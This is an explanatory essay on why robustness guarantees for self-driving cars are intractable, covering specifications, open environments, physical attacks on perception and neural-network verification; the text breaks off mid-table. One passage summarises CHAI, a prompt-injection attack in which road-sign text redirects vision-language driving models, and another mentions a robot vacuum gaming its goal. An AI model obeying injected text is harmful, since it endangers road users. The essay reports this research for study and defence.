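# Why robustness guarantees for self-driving cars on open roads are intractable, and what developers do instead

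## What would a robustness guarantee for a self-driving car say?

A self-driving car uses computers to interpret data from its cameras and other sensors, and it steers, accelerates and brakes on public roads without a person at the controls. Several companies now carry paying passengers in such cars. On an ordinary day, the cars encounter things that no engineer listed beforehand, such as a mattress on the road, a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or a child running out between parked cars. A robustness guarantee would be a proof, or a bound with a stated probability, that the car meets its requirement under every disturbance in a defined set. Engineers have such guarantees for some pieces of software, but not for a whole car on a public road. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a specialist workshop, still describes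 the assurance of autonomous systems in general as unresolved.

### The parts of a driving system

A child steps into the road from behind a parked van as a driverless car approaches. The car first has to sense the child. Its cameras record light, and its radar and lidar measure distance by bouncing radio waves and laser pulses off objects. As long as the van blocks the line of sight, these sensors may not detect the child at all. When the child's head and shoulder clear the bumper, a few laser returns and a patch of pixels change.

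Perception is the software that turns those measurements into a description, such as a pedestrian a certain distance ahead, moving left to right at walking pace. It relies heavily on neural networks, programs whose behaviour engineers shape by training them on examples instead of writing rules. Prediction estimates what will happen over the next few seconds, often as several possible futures, since the child may keep going, freeze or turn back. Planning picks a path and a speed to suit those futures, here probably braking hard, and perhaps swerving if the next lane is empty. Control converts the plan into brake pressure and a steering angle. The car slows, the view past the van changes, and the cycle runs again on new measurements. Engineers call this system a closed loop because each action changes what the sensors pick up next, so an early mistake can cause later ones.

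Claire Sands, Waymo's public affairs manager, told an audience in San Antonio that lidar can identify a child, project the child's path and steer around the child faster than a human eye could classify what it saw, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). Strictly, lidar only measures distances, and other parts of the system do the rest.

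The division matters for proof. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) consider the requirement that a vehicle stop at least ten feet from any pedestrian. The sensors deliver only points and pixels, so perception has to identify the pedestrians, and planning and control have to stop the car. They argue that checking any one of these levels may be feasible, but a claim about the whole car has to cover all of them. Some developers have merged the parts. Tesla uses an "end-to-end neural network" trained on video of human driving, according to The Straits Times' *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Such a design may have no intermediate description that a requirement could refer to.

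### The form of a guarantee

Every verification theorem about a self-driving car has the form given in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016): if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the car's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Here φ (phi) is a written statement of what is assumed about the environment, and ψ (psi) is a written statement of what the car must do. Together they make up the specification.

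Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that the car in the van example is travelling at 17 miles per hour, or 7.6 metres per second. Let φ contain three assumptions: the child appears at least 7 metres ahead, the brakes engage within 0.3 seconds of the child appearing, and the road surface lets the car slow by 7 metres per second every second. Let ψ be that the car stops short of the child's path. The car covers 2.3 metres in the first 0.3 seconds. Braking from speed v at deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, here 7.6²/(2 × 7), or 4.1 metres. The total is 6.4 metres, which is less than 7, so the theorem holds for every child, van and street for which φ is true.

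If the child is only 5 metres ahead, the car can't stop in time. It also can't if the road is wet, because it then slows by only 4 metres per second each second and needs 9.5 metres to stop. The theorem is still true, because it never covered those cases. A false φ is one way a guarantee can be proven and still fail on the road. This happens in practice. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that Waymo's cars have driven into flooded streets and Zoox's have failed to recognise smoke.

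A guarantee can also fail because ψ was the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, so it empties its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. Similarly, a car whose only requirement is never to touch a pedestrian could meet it by never leaving the depot. Verification can establish that a car satisfies ψ, but not that ψ captures what people want from the car, because there is no formal statement of what they want to check ψ against.

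In a real collision, it can be hard to tell whether an assumption was false or a requirement was wrong. A preliminary report by the US accident investigators, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes how a Waymo car with nobody aboard struck a nine-year-old who was crossing mid-block in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, on the morning of 23 January 2026. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) gives the car's speed as about 17 miles per hour before it braked and under 6 at contact. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) paraphrases the company as saying that the car performed exactly as planned.

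Perhaps it did. If anyone had proved "φ implies no contact" for this car, φ must have been false that morning. But NHTSA (2026), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation into a question about ψ: whether the car was appropriately cautious so close to a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Under the invented figures above, a car travelling at 10 miles per hour stops within 3 metres.

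### Worst cases, probabilities and averages

Waymo also claimed, according to The Washington Times (2026), that its own model showed a human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at 14 miles per hour. If that estimate is right, it is a reason to prefer the car to a human driver in that situation, but it does not guarantee how the car will perform in others.

A worst-case guarantee has the form "for every disturbance in the set D, ψ holds", however unlikely the disturbance. The braking theorem is of this kind. A probabilistic guarantee is weaker. It says that ψ fails with probability at most ε, and the engineers have confidence of at least 1 − δ in that bound, where δ allows for the chance that the data were unrepresentative. Russell and colleagues note that learning theory provides such bounds mostly for somewhat unrealistic settings, such as examples drawn independently from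 one unchanging source, and that even there a meaningful bound takes a prohibitively large sample. A probabilistic guarantee also requires a distribution, so someone has to state how often children appear from behind vans, and at what distance. That statement is one of the assumptions in φ and, like the others, can be false.

Average reliability is different from robustness. In *Safety in Autonomous Driving*, Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia (2021) describe an experiment they ran with colleagues, in which a pedestrian hesitates while crossing in front of a self-driving car. They set ranges for when the pedestrian sets off, how far they walk before hesitating and how long they hesitate. They then sampled more than 1,000 cases from those ranges and simulated each one with the driving software of an actual car. The car broke the safety requirement in several dozen cases, so its average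 pass rate was about nine in ten or better. A claim that the car is robust over those ranges would still be false, because a single counterexample disproves it. When the team staged selected cases on a test track with a robotic dummy, they got several unsafe runs and one collision.

A car can also be robust against one kind of failure and still be dangerous in ordinary driving. For example, a car that brakes hard for every drifting plastic bag might be very robust against striking pedestrians but endanger the driver behind it.

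### Open environments and operating limits

Fremont's team could search their ranges because they had chosen them. A public road is the standard example of an open environment, one whose objects, events and behaviours nobody can list in advance. Leahy and colleagues contrast such environments with an assembly plant, where the owners control the surroundings strictly enough to predict everything a robot will do. Outside the plant, designers face what the paper calls "unknown unknowns", aspects of the world they cannot model because they do not know about them.

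Developers respond by limiting where and when the car drives. The automotive standard quoted by Leahy and colleagues defines the operational design domain, or ODD, as the set of conditions in which a driving system "is specifically designed to function". It covers geography, weather, time of day, and the traffic and road features that must be present or absent. In San Antonio, for instance, Waymo carries passengers inside the Loop 410 ring road and stays off highways, Texas Public Radio reports. Fremont and colleagues write that verification can guarantee safety only with respect to the specified domain. A proof usually needs more conditions than the domain specifies. For example, a dry residential street in daylight can be inside a car's ODD and still have a child behind a van 5 metres ahead.

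The kind of automation determines who must respond when φ turns out to be false. With driver assistance, the car may steer and brake by itself, but a person in the driver's seat must watch the road throughout and be ready to take over at once. The industry calls the common form, which does both, Level 2. Global Times' *Chinese companies make new progress in driverless taxi development* cites an official who said it was in 70.5 per cent of new passenger cars in China by July 2026. At Level 3, the person may look away but must take over when the system requests it. In driverless operation, which generally means Level 4, nobody in the car has to watch the road or take over, and the system must reach a safe state by itself when something goes wrong inside or outside its domain. The case for a guarantee is strongest here, because there is no longer a driver to compensate for a false assumption.

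### Three meanings of "intractable"

People who call such a guarantee intractable may mean that it requires too much computation or cannot be computed at all, that the evidence takes too long to gather, or that nobody can write down the full requirement.

Theorists have precise terms for how hard a problem is to compute. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe none exists. A problem is PSPACE-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory and unlimited time. Those problems include many that involve planning against an opponent who responds to each move. A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every instance correctly,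 however long it runs.

All three terms describe how hard a class of cases is at its worst, so particular cases may still be easy. No program can determine, for every possible piece of software, whether it will ever crash. Yet, as Russell and colleagues point out, engineers have mathematically checked seL4, a complete operating-system kernel, against a formal specification, which gives a strong guarantee against crashes. So a hardness theorem about driving does not rule out a proof for a particular car on a particular street. The practical evidence for cars is still discouraging. Fremont and colleagues reported in 2021 that existing methods did not scale to systems with complex learned perception, where a single camera can produce inputs with millions of dimensions. In 2026, Farrell and colleagues still listed black-box components among the field's challenges.

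Collecting enough evidence to support a guarantee can take a long time. Leahy and colleagues give a sample requirement of fewer than one accident per million hours of daylight driving on major highways. Supporting that claim with 95 per cent confidence would take about three million hours without an accident, assuming the hours are independent trials. One car driving twelve hours a day would need almost 700 years. A thousand cars would need about eight months, but unverified cars would be sharing the road with the public throughout, and a substantial change to the software could cast doubt on whether the earlier hours still count as evidence.

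The requirement itself may be hard to write. Society expects human drivers to do what is reasonable, but Leahy and colleagues observe that it is very hard to turn what people find obviously reasonable into a list of requirements for a machine. "Safe" is no easier to define. More computing power or mileage does not make these requirements easier to write.

Easing one of these difficulties tends to make another worse. If φ covers only straight, dry, empty roads, the proof takes little computation, but the assumption fails soon after the car sets out. Broadening φ to resemble a real street requires more computation and leaves more things to define.

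### Who runs driverless cars, and where

Companies already run driverless services without a robustness guarantee. In early December 2026, Alphabet's Waymo has the largest in the United States, covering 15 metropolitan areas by one count (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*) and 13 operating areas by another (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It keeps to surface streets, having suspended freeway driving in all its markets after California barred it from the state's freeways on 11 November (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*). Tesla serves riders only in Texas and Florida, Texas Public Radio reports. Amazon's Zoox carries the public in San Francisco and Las Vegas, but in Santa Monica it so far carries only staff and their friends and families (Los Angeles Times 2026, *Zoox launches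 its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County*). China's largest operator, Baidu's Apollo Go, runs fully driverless services in Shenzhen and Dubai and is still testing in London and Hong Kong. Baidu's results give it a "footprint" of 30 cities (杨 2026, *百度Q3财报*), which does not mean 30 driverless services. Pony.ai, a rival, had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and an operating area of over 1,000 square kilometres in Guangzhou alone, and it began driverless passenger tests in Croatia that month (DoNews, *小马智行Q3 Robotaxi收入同比增165.4%*).

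## Can anyone write down what the car must be robust to?

Proving that a car is robust requires writing down both φ, the assumptions about its environment, and ψ, the requirements on its behaviour. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, explain why both are so hard to specify for a self-driving car. In rush-hour traffic, they write, it may be impossible even to define all the variables of the environment, let alone to model everything it might do. Engineers who verify device drivers avoid this problem by letting the environment do anything that a few loose constraints allow, and proving that the software works regardless. A road model that loose would include cars swerving from every side at every moment, and a program searching for a proof would return too many false alarms to be useful.

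### Changes to pixels and changes to roads

Research on image recognition usually starts with a much smaller environment. For a photograph x that a network labels correctly, the perturbation set contains every image x′ in which each pixel differs from the original by at most ε (|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i). The network is robust at x if it gives every image in the set the same label. Researchers use pixel-by-pixel limits like this as a stand-in for changes a person wouldn't notice. The definition is exact, but checking whether a large network meets it can take too much computation.

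Weather and traffic change images by more than such a limit allows. Pixel brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, and a typical ε is a few levels. Low sun can push a whole patch of the image to 255. A raindrop on the lens blurs whatever is behind it, a delivery van hides the lower half of a pedestrian, and a child in a Halloween costume may have the outline of a pumpkin. Each of these changes some pixels greatly and leaves others unchanged.

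Raising ε doesn't help. A black sticker on white lettering can change a pixel by 255 levels, and a set with ε = 255 contains every possible image. Even at ε = 128, the sets around a photograph of a stop sign and a photograph of a speed-limit sign both contain the same uniform grey image. A network can't give that image both labels, so no network is robust at both photographs.

Engineers can instead define the set by causes, such as a sticker up to a certain size or rain up to a certain rate. The guarantee then depends on how accurately they model each cause and whether they have listed every cause. Researchers who attack perception systems keep finding causes that nobody had listed.

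### Attacks on traffic signs

An adversarial attack is a change designed to make a network err. In 2018, researchers showed that printed stickers could stop a network from detecting a stop sign. Their method, RP2, succeeded 63.5 per cent of the time against the network they designed it for but only 18.9 per cent against another, according to figures collected in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier, using altered speed-limit signs.

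It was unclear whether such attacks work on cars in general until Wang's team tested four 2023 and 2024 models from best-selling brands in the United States. The software in these cars is secret, so the team designed its attacks on publicly available networks and checked whether they also worked on the cars. They put altered stop signs and 25 mph signs on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons and drove towards them at 5 mph. An attack counted as successful if the car did not display the sign to the driver when it should have. The team tested 30 combinations of attack method, network, sign and car, three times each.

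The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 and succeeded every time in the other two, both of which targeted the same car's stop-sign detection. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6 per cent for attacks moved from one network to another. One method that had reportedly fooled an unnamed commercial car in its original paper fooled none of these four.

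The cars' memory of signs may be part of the explanation. The team showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. Hiding a sign from such a car requires an attack to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. Suppose an attack fools the network half the time, and the car has ten independent chances to detect the sign. The probability of hiding a real sign is 0.5¹⁰, about one in a thousand, while the probability of planting a fake one is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, about 999 in a thousand. Real camera frames are not independent, but the gap is large under most assumptions. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier hiding attacks in this way, some reported success rates of 50 to 90 per cent fell to 6.6 per cent or less.

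Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. The one car without a memory for the sign also withstood all six attacks on it, and the only car the attacks worked on had a memory. Each test was also run only three times, and an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight.

UC Irvine (2025), announcing the study, warned that attacks of this kind can make cars ignore road commands or brake without cause. The tests measured what a driver-assistance system displayed, not what a driverless car did, so they support a narrower conclusion. Still, they are a good reason to distrust attack success rates measured on research networks. *The Outline of Deception* (2025), for instance, describes patches along the edges of signs that transferred between such networks up to 74 per cent of the time, though one of the four networks was much harder to fool.

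The failures on commercial cars involve stickers, but many car cameras also register near-infrared light, which people can't see. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) projected infrared patterns onto traffic signs and made networks classify them as signs of the attacker's choice. Success rates reached 100 per cent in some conditions, and the tests included a vehicle moving at up to 30 kilometres per hour. The team assumes that the camera has no infrared filter, the car relies on vision alone, and the attacker can query the sign classifier and see its scores. A car with a stored map of the signs might detect the mismatch, though the team expects that it would then probably brake. They also built a detector for the attack, which scored up to 99 per cent on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

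*Invisible Reflections* describes a related attack, in which reflected infrared laser light caused sign classifiers to err at least 80.5 per cent of the time outdoors with a moving vehicle. The researchers then tried a "certifiable" defence, which issues a certificate when it can prove that no change in its perturbation set could have altered the label. It certified wrongly at least 33.5 per cent of the time. The theorem behind the certificate may well be true and φ false, because the perturbation set probably did not include light spread across a sign.

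### False laser returns and signs that give orders

Each sensor added to a car can be disturbed in new ways. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports experiments on ground vehicles in which false lidar returns shifted the position estimates of three popular localisation programs by more than 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) found that conventional spoofing often fails in cities and indoors, where the surroundings have many distinctive features, and designed a stronger attack that works there. They also found that a car can detect both attacks by comparing its lidar position with data from its inertial sensors, which track its motion without relying on signals from outside the car.

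An attacker may not need electronics. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), flat mirrors made phantom obstacles appear and real ones vanish, which caused Autoware, an open-source driving program, to behave hazardously. Glass buildings also reflect laser beams, even without an attacker.

A deceived sensor doesn't always cause a crash. *SoK* (2025), a survey that traces sensor attacks through the whole driving system, sets out conditions under which a lidar attack that hides an object ends in a collision. For example, the car must rely mainly on lidar when it combines its sensors, and the attack must persist and take effect at close range. These conditions make many attacks less alarming than they appear from laboratory figures, but an environment assumption would have to state them too.

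The list of relevant disturbances can grow when the car's own software changes. Engineers specifying an older sign classifier had no reason to list the meaning of a sentence as a disturbance, but some experimental driving systems now use large vision-language models, which interpret images and text together and can therefore read a sign as an instruction. Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Via Road Signs* (2026) reproduces a summary of CHAI, an attack that exploits this with misleading text. The attack succeeded in 81.8 per cent of simulated driving tests, according to The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (2026). In a hallway, a small robotic vehicle followed a sign reading "Proceed Onward" even while reporting that it might hit something.

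### Why "detect every pedestrian" has no formula

The requirement ψ is no easier to write than φ. To prove that a network detects every pedestrian, engineers would need a formula P(x) that is true of an image x exactly when x shows a pedestrian. Anyone who could write P would already have a perfect detector and wouldn't need to train a network. Seshia and colleagues ask how anyone could specify a module that tells humans from other objects. They suggest that writing a specification may be impossible for tasks resembling the Turing test, in which a machine has to match human judgement. In practice, engineers have a collection of images that people have labelled, which specifies the answer only for those images.

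Any formula would fail on some images, because a woman standing at the kerb and a life-size photograph of her on the side of a bus can produce the same pixels. P would have to be true of the image in one case and false in the other.

Seshia and colleagues therefore propose specifying how the whole car should behave, without a separate specification for the network. "Keep a minimum distance from any object while moving" doesn't refer to pixels, and they consider it straightforward to formalise. This is good advice, but it mostly shifts the difficulty to assumptions about perception. To prove that the car keeps its distance, engineers must assume something like "perception reports every object to within half a metre", and that assumption becomes part of φ.

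They also propose that the car monitor its assumptions as it drives, which they report is feasible in simple cases. A car can measure its own speed and perhaps estimate how slippery the road is. Checking whether it has missed someone is harder, because that would require a better detector than the one being checked.

Narrower requirements on perception are possible. *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving*, a 2023 review by Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, gives an example. If the software labels an object a cyclist with probability above 0.7, it should still label that object a cyclist with probability above 0.6 in each of the next five frames. A program can check this automatically and catch a detector whose labels keep changing. However, a detector would still pass if it never labelled anything as a cyclist, or if it consistently labelled a dustbin as one.

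### A traffic rule in temporal logic

Traffic law looks more promising, because legislators have already written the requirements down. Article 38(3) of China's road traffic regulations prohibits vehicles from passing a red light, but it lets them turn right if they do not hinder other vehicles or pedestrians. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2024), in *REDriver*, use a version of the article in signal temporal logic, a language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its main operators are G, "at all times", and F, "at some time", which can carry a limit in seconds. For a car that isn't turning right, the article becomes:

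G( red ∧ near ∧ ¬right → F[0,3] (speed < 0.5) )

In words, whenever the light is red, the car is within 2 metres of the stop line or junction and it is not turning right, its speed must drop below 0.5 metres per second at some time in the next three seconds. For right turns there is a companion formula:

G( red ∧ near ∧ right ∧ ¬priority → F[0,2] (speed > 0.5) )

Here "priority" means that a vehicle or pedestrian with right of way is within 20 metres ahead. If there is none, the car must be moving within two seconds.

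None of these numbers is in the article. Sun and colleagues explain that they are adjustable constants, meant to make the law less vague in practice. The formulas are precise, but they don't quite match the law. A car that creeps across the junction at 0.4 metres per second satisfies the red-light formula throughout, although it has plainly passed a red light. The companion formula makes a right turn compulsory, though the article only permits it. And if a pedestrian with right of way is 5 metres away, neither formula places any limit on a right-turning car, though the article forbids hindering that pedestrian. Another formula could close each gap, but somebody has to notice the gap first. The same is true of other exceptions, such as a police officer who waves traffic through the red light.

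Article 58(3) requires fog lights and hazard lights on a foggy day but doesn't specify how thick the fog must be. The formal version adds a threshold by representing fog as a number between 0 and 1 and starting the duty at 0.5.

Words like "safe" and "reasonable" are harder to formalize. In the formal literature, as Mehdipour and colleagues point out, a "safety specification" is any statement that something undesired never happens, so "stay in lane at all times" qualifies even though changing lanes is often perfectly safe. The ordinary meaning of "safe" depends on people's perceptions, and the review notes that it isn't obvious which combinations of distance and approach speed would avoid looking dangerous to a pedestrian. Engineers can learn such numbers from data or fix them by rule, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does for following distances, but data on how people drive include things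 drivers shouldn't do. A formula can't answer the federal regulator's question about the Santa Monica collision until someone chooses a speed, a distance from the school and a time of day.

### When the rules conflict

Rules that are individually clear can be impossible to obey together. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Singapore's official driving handbooks. One passage advises drivers to leave a gap of one metre when they pass a parked vehicle, and another prohibits crossing a solid double white line. Suppose a badly parked vehicle leaves 2.5 metres of the lane free beside such a line, and the driverless car is 1.9 metres wide. The car can leave a gap of at most 0.6 metres without crossing the line, so it would have to cross by 0.4 metres to leave a full metre.

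Engineers usually handle such conflicts by ranking the rules by importance. The car picks the path that does best on the most important rule and uses the lower ones only to break ties. If staying inside the line ranks above keeping the gap, the car squeezes past with 0.6 metres to spare; if the order is reversed, it crosses the line. If both rank above making progress, it waits behind the parked car, possibly for hours. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a way to grade a drive afterwards on the same principle. A path fails if another available path would have broken only less important rules.

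The ranking makes the choice explicit, so a regulator can inspect it, but doesn't justify it. It also works badly when the car is unsure what it sees. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a car that must put avoiding pedestrians ahead of avoiding parked vehicles, but recognises pedestrians less reliably. Suppose the software estimates a 2 per cent chance that a shadow is a person, and a nearly 100 per cent chance that the object on the other side is a parked van. A strict ranking sends the car towards the van, because any chance of hitting a person outweighs hitting the van. Engineers could let the car ignore chances below some threshold, but they would have to choose the threshold. The review calls handling priorities under uncertainty "a widely open problem".

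Some researchers try to learn the ranking from people. One study in the review collected crowd-sourced judgements on 92 traffic scenarios and compared a hand-written ranking with several learned ones. Mehdipour and colleagues find the preliminary results encouraging. A ranking learned this way will reflect the views of the people who judged the scenarios, and they may not live where the cars drive.

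### Who decides what counts as safe?

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that better formulas can't solve this problem. They start from the puzzle of the heap. If you remove grains of sand from a heap one at a time, no single removal seems to turn it into something else. The same puzzle applies to a car's speed past a school. Driving at 40 mph is surely unsafe and 5 mph is probably fine, but if the car slows by 0.1 mph at a time, no single step seems to make unsafe driving safe.

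Philosophers disagree about how to explain such cases, and Dobbe and colleagues connect each view to a way of building machines. On one view, there is a sharp boundary that nobody has found yet, so developers should gather more data about what people prefer. On another, "safe" means whatever a community agrees to call safe, so two communities can draw the line in different places without either being mistaken. On a third, there is no fact to discover even with complete information, and the values at stake can't be put on one scale. Its supporters tend to defend a right to refuse the system altogether.

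Nobody can use mathematics to choose between these views, and a developer who writes a number into the specification has chosen one for everybody else. Dobbe and colleagues therefore want the people affected to help write the specification and to have channels for objecting, and they want not building the system to remain an option. In the first version of the paper, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020) mention that Waymo regularly published safety reports and still faced angry residents in Phoenix. A better proof of robustness would not have addressed the residents' complaint, which was that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to be part of a test.

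Both versions mention driving only in passing, and the argument shows less about cars than it may seem to. It gives good reasons to think that no calculation will produce the threshold, but no reason to think that an agreed threshold can't be written down and checked. Legislatures set such thresholds all the time. A 25 mph limit is a somewhat arbitrary answer to a vague question, but a car can obey it. Dobbe and colleagues would probably accept this, since they call technical work necessary though not sufficient. The remaining disagreement is about who sets the number and how the people affected can get it changed.

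### What an incomplete specification can catch

Engineers reply that a specification can be useful without being complete, and the traffic-law formulas above do catch faults even though they are incomplete. In one example from Sun and colleagues, a car's plan for the next eight seconds puts it 0.75 metres past the stop line, still moving at 3.89 metres per second, when the light is due to be red. The plan breaks the formula unless the car almost stops within the following three seconds, and a program can detect this before the car gets there. Their system, REDriver, computes how close a plan comes to breaking a rule, then adjusts the plan as little as it can. They added it to two versions of Apollo, a widely used driving program, and ran scenarios known to provoke violations of Chinese traffic law. REDriver made violations significantly less likely, with little delay and few interventions.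 They assume that the sensor data are accurate, so a spoofed sign or a hidden pedestrian would defeat the check.

Formal analysis can also explain faults that are hard to reproduce in tests. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe a vehicle with three sensible functions: one planned its path, one braked hard if it strayed from the path near an obstacle, and one limited how quickly it could turn its wheels at low speed. On a tight turn next to a concrete barrier, the steering limit made the car stray, the braking function slowed it down, and the lower speed tightened the steering limit further. The car could get stuck stuttering in the middle of an intersection, a fault that people could recognise without a definition of safe driving. An analysis from 2009 traced the behaviour to an unlucky choice of parameters for the planned paths.

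Writing rules down can be useful even when it doesn't lead to a proof. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues recommend formal models partly to find conflicting requirements at the design stage. The conflict between the two Singapore rules, for example, is visible on paper before any car encounters a badly parked vehicle. Seshia and colleagues think an approximate, "likely" specification can be enough for testing a learned component.

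When a car breaks an incomplete specification, engineers have found a fault in the car or a mistake in the rule, but a car that passes has been checked only on the cases that somebody wrote down. For example, a car that turned right on red and cut off a pedestrian would pass both formulas for Article 38(3).

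## Why can the perception system not simply be proved correct?

The pixel-by-pixel perturbation set leaves out most of what happens on a road, but it is exact enough for a computer to reason about. Programs called verifiers take a network, a photograph and a limit ε, and try to prove that no image in the set changes the network's answer. Verifiers now work well on small networks, but a car's perception system is much larger, and the number of cases to check can double with every unit in the network. Each proof also covers only the images very close to one photograph.

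### How a verifier works

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights fixed in training, adds the results, and applies a function to the total. Verification researchers most often study a function called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Take a tiny network with one input and two such units:

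y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5. Testing can't prove that the requirement always holds, because there are infinitely many values of x to try.

The quickest method tracks only the lowest and highest value each unit can take. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. This interval bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because it allows both units to be 1 at once, which would need x to be both 1 and −1.

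Splitting the problem at x = 0 gives a tighter bound. If x is zero or more, the second unit is zero and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is zero or less, the first unit is zero and y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every x, so the true bound is 1 and the requirement holds.

The verifier can sometimes get the same bound without a split by using straight lines. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which is the true maximum. In a deep network, however, the gaps between the lines and the real functions usually add up from layer to layer, so the final bound is again too loose.

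Most leading verifiers combine the two ideas in a procedure called branch and bound. The verifier first computes a bound for the whole perturbation set and stops if that bound proves the requirement. Otherwise, it picks a unit whose input could still be positive or negative, splits the problem into those two cases, and bounds each separately. To prove robustness, the verifier applies this procedure to the margin between the correct label's score and each wrong label's score, and tries to show that the margin stays above zero.

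With k undecided units, there may be 2ᵏ cases to check. A larger ε usually leaves more units undecided, so a verifier may finish in seconds for a change too small to see but not finish in any practical time for one a driver would notice. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) distinguishes complete verifiers, which always reach an answer eventually but may need exponential time, from incomplete verifiers, which use faster approximations but sometimes return "unknown".

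### What the hardness theorem covers

Before 2017, verifiers could handle networks with perhaps 10 to 20 hidden units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) raised this to 300 ReLU units, in tests on 45 prototype networks that tell an unmanned aircraft whether to turn to avoid another one. 300 ReLUs can produce up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases, far too many to check, but the verifier still proved several properties because it could ignore many of the ReLUs during the search.

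The same paper claimed that the general problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and that a computer could check a proposed solution quickly. The problem is to decide whether a ReLU network has any input that satisfies one list of linear inequalities and produces an output that satisfies another. For robustness, the first list describes the perturbation set and the second describes a wrong label, so any solution is a counterexample.

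The claim was right, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found flaws in both halves of the proof. The first half had to show that solutions are quick to check. Katz's team proposed guessing an input and running the network on it, but they set no limit on how many digits that input might need. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which ReLUs are active, which leaves a linear program that computers can solve quickly. The other half translates a logic puzzle into a network, with numbers representing true and false. Because a network's inputs can also take values in between, the original translation could admit solutions that did not solve the puzzle, a flaw Sälzer and Lange also fixed.

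They also showed that the problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer and a single output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) extends the result to networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and no more than four units in any layer, so the problem can be hard even when the input isn't a large image. Estimating the worst output of such a network is also NP-hard, so accepting an approximate answer doesn't help in general.

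The hard cases don't depend on finely tuned weights and don't vanish with a little random noise, according to *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026). Replacing ReLUs with smoother functions doesn't remove the difficulty either, according to *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026). The same paper considers networks whose output becomes their next input. If the number of rounds has no limit, even approximating the worst output is undecidable.

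Proving that a network has no counterexample is coNP-complete, according to *Iterated Narrow Networks*, which means that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. A counterexample is a single image that anyone can quickly check by running it through the network. Nobody knows a comparably short way to prove that there is no counterexample that works for every network, and most theorists doubt that one exists.

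As with other hard problems, particular cases can still be easy. According to Sälzer and Lange, if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the time needed grows only moderately as the rest of the problem grows. Without any ReLUs or similar functions, the problem is a linear program, according to *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026), but such a network could do little more than separate classes with straight lines. Experiments are needed to find out how hard it is to verify networks between these easy cases and the worst case.

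### What verifiers can prove today

Verifier developers compete every year on a shared set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 tools performed on 3,373 problems in the main track, each tool running on one rented machine. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94 per cent), proving the requirement in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182.

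That share depends heavily on which problems the organisers included. Almost a third of the problems involve text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on eight groups of problems, two of which, including Collins Aerospace, are explained below.

| Problems | Input values | Average time limit | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
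|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Text classifiers | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
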